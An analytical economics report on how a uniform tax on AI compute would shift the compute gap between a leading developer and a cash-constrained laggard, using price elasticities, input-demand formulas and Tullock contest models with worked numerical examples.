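# How a Uniform Tax on AI Compute Affects Leading and Cash-Constrained Developers

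## The question: one tax rate, two kinds of developer

Compute is the computing power from specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A uniform compute tax would charge every AI developer the same rate on the compute it buys or uses. Economists and policy writers have discussed such a tax, some as a source of revenue and others as a way to make AI development safer. But a developer that stops buying compute because it has run out of money will react to a higher price differently from one that stops because more chips would not earn back their cost. If one of the two is ahead in building more capable models, the tax may change the size of its lead.

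### What developers want compute for

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates three uses of compute at a leading AI company: inference, which serves customers; capability research, which trains stronger models; and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a tax on compute raises the cost of safety research as well as the other two.

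Compute is also these companies' largest expense. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading companies with published breakdowns. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A 20 per cent tax would cost Anthropic close to $8 billion a year if it kept buying at that pace.

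### Why tax it

Many potential harms from a dangerous AI model fall on people and organisations outside the company that trains it, so the company may have too little reason to spend money on reducing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges whoever causes such a cost. If the charge matches the cost to others, the company weighs it like any other expense and does less of the harmful activity.

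Gan's model illustrates how the problem might look in a race among three labs. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain, yet each lab considers only its own loss when choosing its speed. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival. Gan assumes that racing labs need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, this would take 69 months. Both figures apply to a particular scenario and leave out everyone outside the labs, who would share in both the losses and the benefits. The model also complicates the Pigouvian story a little, because in the main scenario competition for the prize explains more of the haste than the labs' disregard for each other's losses does.

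Compute matters here because it affects the pace of research, though less strongly than one might expect. In Gan's calibration, a lab that halves the share of its compute going to capability research finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. This is partly because the pace rises only with the square root of research compute, and partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. A tax that cut compute purchases by a few per cent would therefore cause little delay.

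Compute is practical to tax because it is already measured. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud providers track usage to the chip-hour, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. Christoph would use this data for tradable permits instead of a tax, with a larger permit requirement for riskier developers, and concedes that "Compute is not harm". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also concedes this, explaining that some models trained with a great deal of compute pose little danger, some small ones pose a lot, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. A uniform tax ignores these differences and charges careful and careless developers the same rate.

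The Stanford economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI's existential risk by noting the "huge externalities" of AI labs' work and asking, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that the others will go ahead whatever it does, so it may as well race too. The right tax rate is much harder to determine, because a Pigouvian rate should equal a cost that nobody has measured. Jones's own simulations illustrate the uncertainty. Over 10 million runs, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

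Agreeing that AI development creates an externality does not settle how to address it. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that labs capture the rewards of powerful AI while society bears the gravest risks. They recommend tax credits for safety research, partly because measures that make American labs pay for the risks look like handicaps in a race with China. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the externality may well be positive, because the industry learns from producing each chip how to make later ones more cheaply. That would call for a subsidy. Both effects can be real at once, in which case the proper tax depends on which is larger.

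Most public argument about the tax concerns jobs and revenue rather than its effects on different developers. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* sorts supporters into those who want to slow job losses and those who want to replace tax revenue that now comes from wages. It opposes both, and quotes Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, the economists behind Brookings' *Future tax policy*, who liken a tax on computing resources to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The two aims also conflict. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* observes that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

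### Who sends the tax in, and who bears it

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable for the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With an ordinary sales tax, the shopper is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. Knowing who fills these roles is not enough to determine the tax's incidence, the economists' term for who ends up worse off once prices have adjusted.

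Suppose a cloud company rents out compute for 1 per unit, and the government introduces a tax of 0.20 per unit. If the company can raise its price to 1.20, its customers bear the whole tax, and pass-through (the share of the tax that reaches the buyer's price) is 100 per cent. If it can raise its price only to 1.10, it keeps 0.90 after tax, and the company and its customers each bear half the tax.

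The distinction matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Oracle might pay the tax while OpenAI bears the cost. Google DeepMind, by contrast, is part of a company that owns an enormous number of chips. A tax only on compute that is sold or rented would miss much of what DeepMind uses, so a uniform tax also has to cover a company's use of its own chips.

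Legislators can set the tax as a fixed sum per unit of compute (a per-unit tax) or as a percentage of the price (an ad valorem tax). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists among possible Pigouvian taxes a per-unit charge on the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) that each company uses. Either kind of tax is uniform if every developer faces the same rate. A tax with a size threshold is not uniform, which excludes the proposal in *Data Taxation* to slow progress towards human-level AI by taxing the training of sufficiently large models.

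At a price of 1, a charge of 0.20 per unit and a tax of 20 per cent are equal. But a large customer that has bargained its price down to 0.80 owes 0.16 per unit under the percentage tax and 0.20 under the per-unit tax, which is 25 per cent of its price. A per-unit tax therefore raises costs proportionally more for buyers who pay less for compute. It also grows relative to the price as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years, so a fixed charge per FLOP that started at 20 per cent of the price would be about 40 per cent after one doubling, unless legislators cut it.

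### Being behind and being short of cash

The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and a laggard is any developer behind it, regardless of how much money either has. A developer is budget-constrained if its cash and the outside finance it can raise run out before it has bought all the compute that would be profitable.

One test is whether a developer given an extra million dollars with no conditions would spend any of it on compute. A budget-constrained developer would, because there are still chips worth more to it than they cost. An unconstrained developer has already bought every unit worth its price and has no reason to buy more. Wanting more chips does not show that a developer is budget-constrained. Epoch AI reports that leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026)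 cites an Anthropic filing stating that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. A company in that position may have plenty of money and be waiting for chips to be made in Taiwan.

A developer with little cash can borrow, so this report treats it as unconstrained if it can finance every purchase worth making. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out, much of it secured on Anthropic's promised lease payments. Larger companies such as Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier.

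Estimates of who uses how much compute show how poorly a developer's position stands in for its finances. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick. For the end of 2025 its central estimates were:

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
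| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

The ranges around these figures are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, and compute is not the same as model quality. Still, the developers in the bottom two rows seem to be behind without being poor. Meta's lab has a parent company with a huge stock of chips. SpaceX has since rented out some of its data-centre capacity, to Anthropic and Google among others, which suggests that a lack of chips is not what holds its own lab back. A developer with fewer resources can also be close to the frontier. Epoch AI counts such companies as frontier developers if they compete globally on capability, and gives the leading Chinese labs as the example.

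### Two opposite guesses

People who think about a uniform compute tax tend to reach one of two contradictory conclusions about whom it hurts.

According to the first argument, the tax squeezes a developer that cannot raise more money, because whatever it pays in tax it cannot spend on chips. A richer rival pays the tax out of profits or borrows a little more and carries on. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a similar point, warning that higher costs would particularly discourage smaller firms with fewer resources, but it is talking about firms that adopt AI, not those that develop it. If the lagging developer is the one short of money, the tax should put the leader further ahead.

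The second guess is that the tax should narrow the gap between the leader and other developers. A developer with four times the compute pays four times the tax, so the burden falls mostly on whoever buys the most compute, which is often the leader. Faivre and Cen make a similar point about a tax on electricity, whose burden would roughly scale with the size of an AI company.

Each of these arguments skips a step. The first depends on a rich developer continuing to buy as much as before. But a company that buys only compute worth its price will drop its least valuable purchases when the price rises, possibly many of them. The second treats a large tax bill as a large loss of compute. A bill proportional to size takes the same fraction from every developer, but that doesn't determine how many chips each one gives up. The answer depends on the proportion by which each developer cuts its purchases.

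The answer matters for safety because in several models of AI races, a developer with a larger lead can take more care. For example, in the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a developer with a big enough cost advantage can both win and spend heavily on safety, though a small advantage can make things worse. The total amount of compute matters as well as how it is divided. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more resources for every firm can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how many firms are racing.

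### A leader with 4 units and a laggard with 1

This report uses one example throughout. The leader buys 4 units of compute and the laggard buys 1. Each unit costs 1, so the leader spends 4 and the laggard spends 1. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, which here is 4. This gap is wider than in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, where the largest user had about 2.8 times as much compute as the smallest.

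The government then imposes a tax of 20 per cent. Except in later variations that change these assumptions, the tax is passed through in full, so both developers face a price of 1.20 and can get as many chips as they are willing to pay for at that price. If neither changed its purchases, the leader would owe 0.80 and the laggard 0.20.

Whether the lead shrinks depends on how it is measured. If both developers halved their compute, to 2 units and 0.5, the ratio would still be 4, but the difference would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. The effect on their models' capabilities, or on the number of months between them, depends on how compute turns into capability. The example also doesn't specify why each developer stopped buying compute where it did, so either, both or neither may be budget-constrained. The tax revenue goes to some purpose that helps neither developer.

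## Price theory: how each developer cuts its purchases

Suppose that the laggard is budget-constrained, the leader is not, and each decides what to buy without regard to the other. A developer's price elasticity of demand for compute is the percentage by which it reduces its purchases for each 1 per cent rise in the price. Demand is elastic if this figure is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

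An elasticity of one is the dividing line because purchases then fall as fast as the price rises, leaving total spending unchanged. A buyer with elastic demand cuts purchases enough to spend less in total, while a buyer with inelastic demand buys slightly less compute and spends more. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that also performs useful computation, uses this rule to determine how spending on running AI models responds to price.

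### A laggard with a fixed budget

If compute costs 1 per unit before a tax at rate t, a developer with a compute budget of B can buy B/(1 + t) units. The laggard in the example has a budget of 1, so a 20 per cent tax cuts its purchases from 1 unit to 1/1.20, or 0.83. It still spends 1, but 0.17 of that goes to the government.

The laggard spends the same amount at any price, so its elasticity is exactly one. Its purchases fall by 17 per cent rather than 20 because elasticity describes small changes, and each successive 1 per cent price rise reduces its purchases by slightly less compute than the one before. The formula doesn't include how much the laggard values compute, so even if its prospects doubled, it would still buy 0.83 units unless it received more money. The formula also treats the budget as fixed, although a tax might make investors less willing to provide it.

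### A leader that buys until compute stops paying

To calculate where an unconstrained leader stops buying compute, we need a formula for the compute's value. A convenient one is A·X^b, where X is the amount of compute, A sets the scale, and b, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra units lose value. Jensen and colleagues use a power law like this to relate a model's performance to compute, because neural networks have tended to improve that way in experiments. Using it for the money value of compute is a further assumption, because that value also depends on how much customers will pay for better performance.

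With A = 4 and b = 0.5, X units of compute are worth 4 times the square root of X, and the marginal value of compute is 2 divided by the square root of X. The leader buys compute until its marginal value falls to the price. Before the tax, the price is 1, so the leader buys 4 units, which are worth 8 and cost 4. The tax raises the price to 1.20, and the leader cuts its purchase to 2.78 units.

For other values of A and b, the worth of a little more compute is A·b·X^(b−1). Setting this equal to the price p and solving for X gives the leader's demand:

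X = (A·b / p)^(1/(1−b))

The leader's elasticity is the exponent 1/(1−b), because the elasticity of a power function is its exponent, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. It is 2 when b is 0.5 and 5 when b is 0.8, and it is always above one because 1−b is between zero and one. When b is high, the last units are nearly as valuable as the ones before them, so a small price rise makes a large block of purchases unprofitable.

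The leader therefore cuts its compute by 31 per cent and the laggard by 17 per cent, so the compute ratio falls from 4 to 3.33. This contradicts the guess that a rich developer would pay the tax and keep buying as much compute as before. The leader can easily afford the 1.22 units it drops, but with the tax they would no longer earn back their cost.

A more detailed model gives a similar elasticity. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a developer with no competitors that chooses the size of its language model, how much data to train it on and how much of its output to sell. Training compute is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data. If data is plentiful, cheaper compute leads the developer to increase both. In an intermediate version of the model, each grows at most roughly in proportion to the compute that a dollar buys, so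 training compute grows at most with the square of that amount, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2. Hao and Merrill also calculate how slowly the benefits of quality would have to diminish for the industry's current training budgets to maximise profit. At that rate, the elasticity would be about 2.6. These are upper limits on growth over large changes in price, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a 20 per cent tax.

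### When the compute ratio rises

If the leader has a constant elasticity ε, the tax multiplies its purchases by (1 + t)^(−ε). It multiplies the laggard's by (1 + t)^(−1). Dividing one by the other gives a general rule:

new compute ratio = old compute ratio × (1 + t)^(1−ε)

If the laggard's budget is fixed, the ratio rises only if the leader's elasticity is below one. In every row of the example below, the tax is 20 per cent, and the laggard buys 0.83 units and pays 0.17 in tax.

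| Leader's elasticity | Leader's compute | Compute ratio | Leader's tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.65 | 4.38 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.33 | 0.56 |

Comparing total spending is a simpler way to see why the threshold is one. Both developers pay the same price per unit, so the ratio of their compute equals the ratio of their total spending, including the tax. The laggard's spending is fixed at 1, so the tax widens the ratio exactly when it raises the leader's spending.

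The tax's effect on the ratio of the leader's purchases to the laggard's depends on which developer is short of money. Suppose the leader is constrained to a budget of 4, while the laggard is well funded and has an elasticity of 2. The leader then buys 3.33 units and the laggard 0.69, so the ratio rises to 4.8. If both are constrained, or if neither is and they have the same elasticity, the ratio stays at 4. The tax puts a cash-constrained developer at a relative disadvantage only if its rival's demand is inelastic.

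The table also shows why tax bills are a poor guide to who loses ground. At an elasticity of 0.5, the leader pays more than four times as much tax as the laggard, yet the ratio of its compute to the laggard's still rises. The leader's bill is smallest in the bottom row, where it loses the most compute, because it buys less and so owes less tax. Under a uniform tax, the ratio of the two bills always equals the compute ratio, so a leader that pays several times as much may have kept all of its lead.

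If the leader's elasticity is 0.5, the difference between the developers shrinks from 3 units of compute to 2.82, even though the ratio rises. Because the leader starts with four times as much compute, the difference grows only if its elasticity is below about a quarter. Capability may change less than either the ratio or the difference. If performance rises with the square root of compute, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, the ratio of the two developers' performance starts at 2 and becomes 1.83 if the leader's elasticity is 2, or 2.09 if it is 0.5.

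### What would make the leader's demand inelastic

The formula A·X^b cannot produce an elasticity below one. That would require the value of extra compute to fall more steeply as the leader buys more, so that halving its compute would more than double the value of its last unit.

A fixed training target would make the leader's purchases unresponsive to price as long as the project stayed profitable. If the leader has designed a training run that needs exactly 4 units, it gets no model with 3.9 and has no use for 4.1. It would therefore still buy 4 units at a price of 1.20, which gives an elasticity of zero and a compute ratio of 4.8. If the tax were high enough to make the whole project unprofitable, the leader would buy nothing.

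Hao and Merrill's model contains a milder version of this case, in which the developer has run out of new training data. The most profitable model size then depends on the amount of data, not the price of compute. After a price rise, the developer would pay more to train the same model, but it would sell less of the model's output and so need less compute to serve customers. Hao and Merrill also find that the industry's recent training budgets would not maximise profit under a data limit. A fixed target seems to describe a single, already planned training run better than it describes a company's purchases over several years.

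Demand can also be inelastic because a developer has little to use in place of compute and its customers will tolerate higher prices. A textbook formula for the demand for an input, which economists usually credit to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks, combines the two. For a developer that uses compute and researchers, it is:

ε = (1−s)·σ + s·η

Here s is compute's share of the developer's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the developer raises its ratio of researchers to compute when compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to wages, and η is the price elasticity of its customers' demand. When compute becomes more expensive, the developer can rely more on its researchers (the first part of the formula), but it also has to raise its prices and so sells less (the second part). The formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, that wages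 stay the same and that the developer's prices rise in line with its costs.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Most of the evidence on σ comes from a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies increase compute per employee a lot when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes.

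Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, well above one. They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. In this version σ is −0.10. The model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

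The two versions give opposite answers, and the data cannot show which is right. When Whitfill and Wu varied the sample and methods, their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 in the version with raw compute and from −0.77 to 0.13 in the version with large experiments. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to their main ones. However, the main raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is above one, and it fell below one, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

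Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 per cent, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be biased.

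The version with large experiments may also understate substitution under a tax. The number of large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute used in its largest training run. A taxed developer could keep that number up by making its largest model somewhat smaller. The near-zero estimate applies if the developer keeps its largest model the same size.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from studies of labour and capital in the rest of the economy. Their estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with one study of American manufacturing at 0.7. Davidson's best guess for AI research is higher, between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that if σ were 0.7, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers working with today's compute could make software progress only about six times faster, which Davidson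 finds implausible. That argument is about an extreme case, far from a 20 per cent price change. Another of Davidson's reasons is more relevant to a tax. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because firms eventually reorganise around inputs that have become cheaper. A permanent tax should therefore lead to more substitution than a price spike.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said they could save compute by running smaller experiments, designing experiments better, stopping unpromising runs early and working on improvements that need no large experiments. They disagreed about how much this would help.

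The mathematics is also disputed. Whitfill and Wu, like Davidson, assume that σ is the same however much compute a developer has. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* quotes the economist Peter Pedroni, who considers this kind of formula inappropriate. The post's main objection is that the formula leaves out how today's discoveries make later research more productive. This omission matters more for forecasting an explosion of progress than for predicting the response to a modest price rise.

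Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, which seems right. They suggest that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Customers' demand, and what the estimates imply together

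Estimates of η also differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one for the use of language models. *State of AI* (2026) describes demand as inelastic overall on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It finds that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices while hobbyists move to cheaper models. Switching to a cheaper model would help buyers less under a uniform tax, because the tax raises every developer's costs.

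Other papers choose a value without measuring it. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an energy-use forecast, sets the elasticity of demand for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts an elasticity above one, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

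Suppose that compute is 60 per cent of costs, near the top of Epoch AI's range for leading companies, and that η is 1.1. If σ is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimate, the leader's elasticity is about 1.7 and the tax lowers the compute ratio from 4 to about 3.5. If σ is zero, the elasticity is 0.66 and the ratio rises to about 4.3. The ratio stays at 4 if σ is 0.85, which is within Davidson's range, and it hardly changes across that range. If customers are less sensitive to price, with an η of 0.5 for example, the ratio rises to about 4.2 even if σ is 1. These calculations apply estimates for research to all of a company's compute, including the part that serves customers, so they indicate only a plausible range.

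They also assume that the laggard has a fixed budget for compute alone. If the budget also covers salaries, the laggard can move money between chips and staff, and its elasticity becomes (1−s)·σ + s. The leader's elasticity exceeds this by s·(η−1), which does not depend on σ. Both developers can replace compute with researchers equally well, so the ratio rises only if customers' demand is inelastic. With an η of 1.1, it would fall very slightly, to 3.96. The disputed estimates of σ therefore matter most when the laggard cannot move money between chips and staff, for instance because a lender will finance chips but not salaries.

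Developers with little compute already rely on substitutes for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It examines whether such companies can stay competitive through talent and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). To the extent that they can, the capability gap changes less than the compute ratio does.

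It would be better to observe how developers respond to an actual price rise of about this size, and there have been some examples. The Chinese journalist 潘 reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30 per cent in June 2026 and that Amazon announced a rise of about 20 per cent for reserved blocks of chips from July. But scarce components and strong demand, including growing demand from developers themselves, drove these increases. If developers bought more compute that summer, it would therefore not show that they were indifferent to price.

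### A tax large enough to end the constraint

A tax reduces both how much compute the laggard wants and how much it can afford. Suppose the laggard values X units of compute as the leader does, at 4 times the square root of X. At the pre-tax price of 1, it wants 4 units and can afford 1. At a price p, it wants 4/p² units and can afford 1/p. The amount it wants falls faster as the price rises, and the two amounts are equal, at 0.25 units, once a 300 per cent tax has quadrupled the price.

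The leader also buys 0.25 units at that price, so the compute ratio is 1 and its lead in compute is gone. But equalising the two developers this way cuts their combined purchases by 90 per cent, from 5 units to 0.5. A still higher tax would cut both developers' purchases equally.

A laggard that sees less value in compute stops being cash-constrained at a lower tax rate. If it would want only 1.44 units before the tax, a 44 per cent tax is enough to end the constraint. The compute ratio falls as the tax rises to that rate, reaching 2.78. At higher rates, both developers are unconstrained with an elasticity of 2, so the ratio stays at 2.78.

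None of this happens if demand is inelastic. If both developers have an elasticity of 0.5, a laggard that initially wants 4 units still wants 3.65 after a 20 per cent tax but can afford only 0.83. Once the price has quadrupled, it wants 2 units and can afford 0.25, which is an eighth of what it wants, compared with a quarter before the tax. The leader buys the 2 units it wants, so the compute ratio is 8. The leader now spends 8, twice as much as before the tax, so the ratio can keep rising only until the leader also runs short of cash.

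## Contest theory: when the tax leaves the race unchanged

How much compute a developer wants may depend on how much its rival buys. Economists study this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which each side spends money or effort to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not recover what they spent. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) lists lobbying, lawsuits, wars, sports and patent races among the applications.

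A contest success function is the formula that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. In the simplest version of the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If effort means compute, and the leader has X units and the laggard Y, the leader's chance is:

X / (X + Y)

A leader with four times as much compute as the laggard therefore wins 80 per cent of the time.

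### The leader's best response

Suppose winning is worth V to the leader and compute costs p per unit. The leader's expected profit is V·X/(X + Y) − pX. A little more compute raises its chance of winning at the rate Y/(X + Y)², so it keeps buying until V·Y/(X + Y)² has fallen to p. Solving for X gives the leader's best response to whatever the laggard buys:

X = √(V·Y/p) − Y

Suppose the prize is worth 25 and the laggard's budget is 1. Before the tax, the price is 1 and the laggard buys 1 unit, so the leader buys √25 − 1 = 4 units and has an 80 per cent chance of winning.

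If the laggard also values the prize at 25, one more unit of compute is worth about 4 to it, four times the price, so it spends its whole budget. With unlimited money, it would respond to the leader's 4 units by buying 6, and the two would eventually settle at 6.25 units each. In this example, the laggard buys less than the leader only because it lacks cash.

A 20 per cent tax raises the price to 1.20, and the laggard can now afford 0.83 units. The leader's best response is √(25 × 0.83/1.20) − 0.83, which is 3.33 units. These cost 4 at the new price, the same amount the leader spent before the tax. The compute ratio is still 4 and the odds are still 80 to 20, although the two developers together buy 4.17 units instead of 5.

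The leader buys less compute for two reasons. If the laggard had kept its 1 unit, the higher price alone would have reduced the leader's purchase to 3.56 units. This response is inelastic, as it always is for the developer with more compute when its rival's purchases stay fixed. Since the laggard drops to 0.83 units, the ratio would rise to about 4.3 if the leader responded only to the price. But the leader also needs less compute to beat a weaker rival, so it cuts another 0.23 units. Together, the two cuts give an elasticity of exactly one, the value at which a tax leaves the ratio unchanged.

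### Why the tax acts like a change of units

This result doesn't depend on the numbers. Let M be the money the leader spends on compute and N the money the laggard spends, so that they buy M/p and N/p units. The leader's chance of winning is then:

(M/p) / (M/p + N/p) = M / (M + N)

The price cancels out. The leader's expected profit, V·M/(M + N) − M, doesn't contain the price either, and the tax doesn't change a budget set in money. Each developer therefore chooses among the same amounts of spending, with the same consequences for its profit, so the best amount to spend is the same as before the tax.

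If the laggard spends a budget of B, the leader spends √(V·B) − B. Dividing by B gives the compute ratio:

compute ratio = √(V/B) − 1

The tax can change this ratio only by changing the prize or the laggard's budget.

The argument works for any contest success function in which multiplying everyone's compute by the same number leaves everyone's chances unchanged. In symbols, if qᵢ is developer i's chance of winning, the requirement is that for every positive number c:

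qᵢ(c·X₁, …, c·Xₙ) = qᵢ(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Under a tax at rate t, the same spending buys 1/(1 + t) times as much compute as before. Since that factor is the same for every developer, the same spending levels also give each developer the same chance of winning. If those levels were an equilibrium before the tax, meaning that no developer would gain if it alone changed its spending, they are therefore still an equilibrium after it. A 20% tax has the same effect as making the unit of compute a sixth smaller without changing its price.

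This holds for any number of developers, whether none, some or all of them are budget-constrained. Suppose the laggard has plenty of cash but values the prize at only 6.25. Its best response to the leader's 4 units is √(6.25 × 4) − 4, which is again 1 unit. The tax reduces its purchase to 0.83 units, the same as for the cash-constrained laggard.

In the more general Tullock contest, the chance of winning is proportional to compute raised to a power R. Luck matters a lot when R is low, and as R grows, the developer with more compute becomes closer to certain to win. The tax is neutral for every value of R, but how much a leader spends against a constrained rival depends on R. In the example, the leader spends 4 when R is 1. When R is 2, it spends only about 3.50 and wins 92 per cent of the time, because a smaller lead is enough to make it nearly certain of beating a rival that cannot respond.

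Rent seekers spend money to obtain a privilege or prize, as lobbyists do, and rent dissipation is the loss of the prize's value through the costs of competing for it. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) shows that when contestants have limited budgets, a lower R can lead to more dissipation. This is counterintuitive because a lower R makes the contest respond less strongly to spending, which should discourage it. The paper also notes that total spending may understate the cost of the contest if contestants have to borrow.

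### What the result assumes

The tax is neutral in this model only under some strong assumptions:

- **Only relative compute affects the chances of winning.** Contests based on differences, discussed below, break this assumption.
- **The prize is fixed.** If the tax also reduced the prize from 25 to 22.5, for example because customers bought less at higher prices, the compute ratio would fall to 3.74. Jensen and colleagues also fix the prize in their model, and caution that their result on subsidising one developer depends on it.
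- **Each budget is a fixed sum of money.** If the tax led investors to cut the laggard's budget from 1 to 0.9, the ratio would rise to 4.27. If the laggard were instead short of chips and could get 1 unit at either price, the ratio would fall to 3.56. The section on financing and chip supply drops this assumption.
- **The price rises by the same percentage for everyone.** Full pass-through is not necessary. If the price rose only to 1.10, both developers would cut their purchases by 9 per cent. The section on financing and chip supply considers unequal price rises.
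- **The tax covers all the compute that counts in the contest.** Suppose the laggard already owned half of its 1 unit and the tax applied only to new purchases. It would end up with 0.92 units, and the ratio would fall to 3.77.
- **Developers use compute only to win.** The section on models of AI races adds spending on safety.
- **Developers correctly work out their best responses.** The section on laboratory experiments examines how people actually behave in contests.

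The second and third assumptions seem the most doubtful for AI companies. Their revenue depends on how good their models are as well as on which company has the best one, and their budgets depend on what investors expect them to earn.

### Hard caps and higher costs

A budget limit and a higher price can have very different effects on a contest. Economists worked through the difference in a debate about political lobbying. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, modelled two lobbyists bidding for a prize such as a government contract. Both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins. This is an all-pay auction, the limit of the Tullock contest as R becomes very large.

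Suppose the prize is worth 25 to the leader and 10 to the laggard, and neither is short of cash. No pair of fixed bids is stable. If the laggard always bid 3, the leader would bid slightly more. The laggard would then do better to bid nothing, and the leader could cut its bid. In equilibrium, each side chooses its bid at random. By Che and Gale's formulas, the leader wins 80 per cent of the time and spends 5 on average, while the laggard spends 2 on average.

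If a law forbids bids above 4, the laggard can bid 4 and be sure of at least a tie, which is worth 5 to it on average. Both sides therefore always bid 4, each wins half the time, and total spending rises from an average of 7 to 8. Spending rises because the leader can no longer outbid the laggard, which gives the laggard more reason to compete. In this example, any cap between 3.5 and 5 increases total spending, while a lower one reduces it. Che and Gale suggest that capping each firm's research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. A cap can also draw in weaker competitors that would not otherwise bid.

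The increase in spending depends on the judge being impartial. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) extends the model to a politician who prefers one lobbyist's position. In this version, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected total spending.

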